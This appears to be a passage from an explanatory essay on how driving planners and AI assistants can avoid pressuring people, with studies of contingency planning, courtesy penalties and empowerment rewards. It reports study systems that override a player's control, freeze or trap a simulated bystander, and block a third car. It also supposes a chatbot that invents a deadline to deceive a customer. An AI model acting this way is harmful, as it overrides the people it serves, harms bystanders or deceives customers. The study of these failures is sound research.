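For a worst-case planner, the advantage of waiting for an answer is

$$\min_{h} \max_{b} u(b,h) \;\ge\; \max_{b} \min_{h} u(b,h)$$

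where *b* is what the car does after seeing her response *h*. A plan that can adapt never has a lower worst payoff than a fixed one, provided the information arrives in time and costs nothing to get. But the worst payoff may be no higher either. At the junction it is 0, the same as for waiting, because she might not yield. A worst-case planner that is able to block would still do so, for a guaranteed 6. If it can't block, a designer can at least tell it to break ties by the average, and the frozen car starts to move.

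In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) built a contingency planner that learns from examples how drivers respond. They tested it in a driving simulator on left turns, right turns and overtaking, with another car that only sometimes gave way. Each planner made 90 attempts at locations it had not trained on. A clean success meant finishing as quickly as an expert driver would, with no near-collision.

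| Planner | Reached the goal | Clean successes |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner | 83 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Commits to one path that is safe whatever the other car does | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Assumes the other car will follow the path planned for it | 82 of 90 | 30 of 90 |

The planner with a single safe path always reached its goal, but only after letting the other car pass. The planner that assumed cooperation nearly collided whenever the other car didn't yield. In most attempts, the contingency planner avoided both problems by entering the intersection, watching the other car and then turning or waiting.

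The researchers scripted both the other car's behavior and the training examples, so the car's reactions were easier to interpret than a real driver's. A real driver may slow down to look for a parking space and then speed up again.

A car that moves forward to learn what another driver will do also influences her. Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish active planners, which provoke the other driver into showing her intention, from passive ones, which adapt to what she does but ignore their own effect on her. Active planning is faster because the car learns her intention sooner. But if the front of the car enters her lane, her reaction is partly a response to pressure. The test measured time and near-collisions, so it did not distinguish a driver who braked in alarm from one who waved the car through.

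A robot can signal without getting in anyone's way. In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu proposes a safety system with two layers. The inner layer overrides the robot's movement to prevent a collision, and the outer layer uses lights, sounds or vibrations to guide people away from situations that would require an override. These cues have to be true, because a robot that used false ones would be manipulating people instead of pressuring them.

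### Charging the planner for other people's costs

The car at the junction blocks the lane because the other driver's loss isn't in its payoff. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* puts it there. The car minimizes

$$C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big\}$$

where *C*<sub>self</sub> is its own cost, *C*<sub>*H*</sub> is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and *C*<sub>*H*</sub><sup>alt</sup> is what her cost would otherwise have been. The weight λ sets how much her loss counts. The car pays for making her worse off but earns nothing for making her better off. The researchers chose this because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

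Suppose blocking leaves the other driver 2 units worse off, while creeping and waiting leave her no worse off. Blocking is then worth 6 − 2λ to the car.

| Weight λ | Charge for blocking | Blocking is worth | Choice with {yield, continue} | Choice with all three responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Block | Block |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Block | Block |
| 2.75 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Creep | Block |
| 3.5 | 7 | −1 | Creep | Wait |

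With the set {yield, continue}, creeping is worth 1, so any charge above 5 makes it better than blocking. With all three responses in the set, the car's best alternative to blocking is waiting, which is worth 0, so the charge has to exceed 6. A designer who widens the prediction set for safety may therefore also have to raise the courtesy weight.

#### Compared with what?

The charge depends on a baseline, as the definitions of coercion did. The researchers tried three answers to what the driver would otherwise have had:

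- the road without the automated car
- an automated car that does everything it can to help her
- an automated car that goes on doing what it was doing before

The choice of baseline matters, for example, when a human driver wants to turn right in front of an automated car coming from her left. Under the third baseline, the courteous car goes first, because she would have had to wait for it anyway. Under the other two, it slows down and lets her turn.

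The third baseline also has a loophole. Once a car has stopped across her lane, its previous behavior is standing still there, so it receives no penalty for staying. The penalty has to apply before the car enters the lane.

#### What the tests found

In simulated lane changes, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap, and the human driver braked less. When she drove faster, the courteous car merged behind her instead of in front. At a left turn, it waited in the middle of the intersection until she passed.

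The automated car behaved more strangely when an obstacle blocked its lane. It had to use the oncoming lane to get around the obstacle, and a third car was following behind. With a high enough courtesy weight, the automated car backed up to block the third car until the oncoming human driver had passed. The formula counted only the inconvenience to that driver, so it did not penalize the automated car for holding up the third car.

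The researchers also examined 153 lane changes by real drivers on a California highway. They used 100 to learn what objective the drivers seemed to be pursuing and the other 53 to test the result. Planned paths were closer to the real ones when the learned objective included courtesy. This suggests that drivers consider the people they merge in front of, though a driver who leaves a large gap may just be afraid of getting hit. The study did not test a courteous car with real drivers.

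The method needs an estimate of the other person's cost function, and the researchers assumed that the car knew it. If the estimate is wrong, the planner could harm someone without being penalized. The penalty's weight is also hard to choose. A designer can learn it from human drivers, but then the car will be only as considerate as they are.

### Keeping people's options open

An assistant can also help someone without estimating her goals or costs. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions can change what happens next. The reward is

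$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot E_{\text{human}}$$

where *R*<sub>original</sub> covers the assistant's other duties, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets the weight of her empowerment.

In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the center of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. When an assistant guessed her goal from two candidates and the right one was among them, she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right one was missing, she reached her goal in 55% of trials. The assistant sometimes put a block on her real destination, and she stood next to it until time ran out. With the empowerment assistant, she reached her goal in every trial but needed 4.8 steps.

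The failure with the missing goal is another case of a set that is too narrow. Rewarding empowerment avoids this failure because it doesn't use a list of goals that could be wrong, but it takes extra steps.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the site. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also earned a reward for empowerment. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so the copilot used a substitute, the spread of positions the lander reached after random commands.

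Players said the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the lander higher, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said they had gained stability but lost some sideways control. When the researchers set *c* too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have ended the lander's ability to go anywhere else.

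*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar example of the same conflict. A family that has a child has fewer choices of vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages families from having children. The paper's method estimates empowerment in more complicated settings, including a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for the older method. A model trained to imitate people played the human's part.

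#### A coding assistant that stops

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part that was based on a wrong assumption. The team trained the model to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

To find those points, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in code written by people. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if each piece of text has a 90% chance of following the last, six pieces together have a 53% chance and seven have a 48% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the training example ends after six pieces.

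In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to the comparison model. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them at a 31% higher rate. They also deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Unlike a platform that steers customers toward its forecasts, the assistant does the part of the work that is already predictable and leaves the rest to the person.

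The method assumes that unpredictable text marks an important decision. But a variable name can be hard to predict and matter little. A standard but insecure way of storing passwords may be easy to predict, in which case the assistant would write the insecure code without pausing.

#### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that preserves its user's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its measured empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

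The table shows how often this happened with an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment and with one that inferred the user's goal.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

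The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but its reward didn't include the bystander's empowerment. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the version that inferred goals did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this version treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other version expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

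More power didn't always make the assistant worse for bystanders. With the empowerment reward, the rate of bystander losses fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystanders' way. But the rate counts any loss, however small, so it doesn't measure how much the bystanders lost.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for empowering both the user and the bystander. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached her goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but note that the question of whose options should count more has no correct answer.

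All the people in these grids were simulated, and the bystanders never learned to resist. But the same conflict exists at the junction, where a robotaxi may keep its passenger's options open by blocking the main road for the other driver, who is a bystander.

### The four designs compared

| Design | What it limits | What it must know about the person | Evidence from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
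| SLIDE | Influence that could end in an unavoidable collision | How she is likely to move, given the robot's plan | None |
| Contingency planning | Commitment before her intention is clear | What she might do, and how to recognize it in time | None |
| Courtesy term | Costs to her beyond a chosen baseline | Her costs, and what she would otherwise have had | Recorded lane changes, but no encounters with a courteous car |
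| Empowerment | Loss of control by the person it assists | Her possible actions and their effects, but not her goals | 20 players of a landing game and 18 programmers |

A designer can combine these methods because they limit different things. A car could have a safety filter that checks for collisions and a courtesy penalty for delaying others, and still edge forward to the line to see whether someone will let it in. But all of these methods can miss a false claim. If a chatbot invents a deadline, a collision check won't catch it, and a courtesy penalty may not either if the chatbot's model of what harms the customer leaves out being deceived.

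### What to record

Limits on a planner can fail without anyone noticing, so a developer also needs records of what happens to people. Coverage alone isn't enough, because a system can keep its coverage high by pushing people into its prediction set. The following figures are invented for a fleet of cars:

| Monthly figure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Responses inside the prediction set | 90% | 90% |
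| Average number of responses in the set | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Drivers who changed course after the car moved | 12% | 30% |
| Drivers left with one acceptable option | 3% | 20% |

The bottom two rows suggest that the cars have started to force people's responses. Someone who saw only the top two rows would conclude that the predictor had improved, since smaller sets now give the same coverage.

The developer should record coverage and set size separately for groups such as cyclists, wheelchair users or terse customers. With 100 encounters from a group, measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and reducing this to 1 point takes 900 encounters. For a small group, collecting that many may take months.

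For a car, **changes of course** include hard braking, swerving and giving up a merge. Pandya and colleagues tracked when their simulated human switched goals, and about 18% of the moments in their test data were at or next to a switch. A rise in the same count after a software update could be a warning sign. People also change course for their own reasons, so the developer needs a comparison. When two safe plans score almost equally, the planner could choose between them at random, which would show how much each one changes what people do.

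An assistant's acceptance rate is ambiguous because a customer may accept an offer under pressure. Her later behavior is more informative. The programmers' deletions showed whether they wanted the code they had accepted, and a store can likewise count returns and cancellations.

For each decision, the developer can record how many acceptable responses the person had after the car's move and how many she would have had if the car had waited. Yang and colleagues make a similar comparison with a reference assistant, and their results are a reason to include people who aren't the system's users. Adding up the options people lost across a fleet also reveals pressure that rules about single maneuvers miss.

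These counts depend on a model of what people can acceptably do. If the planner uses the same model, an error in it affects both the plan and the record. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a driver can easily change lanes, the planner will cut in front of her and then record that she still had a choice. People could catch such errors by reviewing a sample of encounters by hand, including some in which nothing seemed to go wrong.
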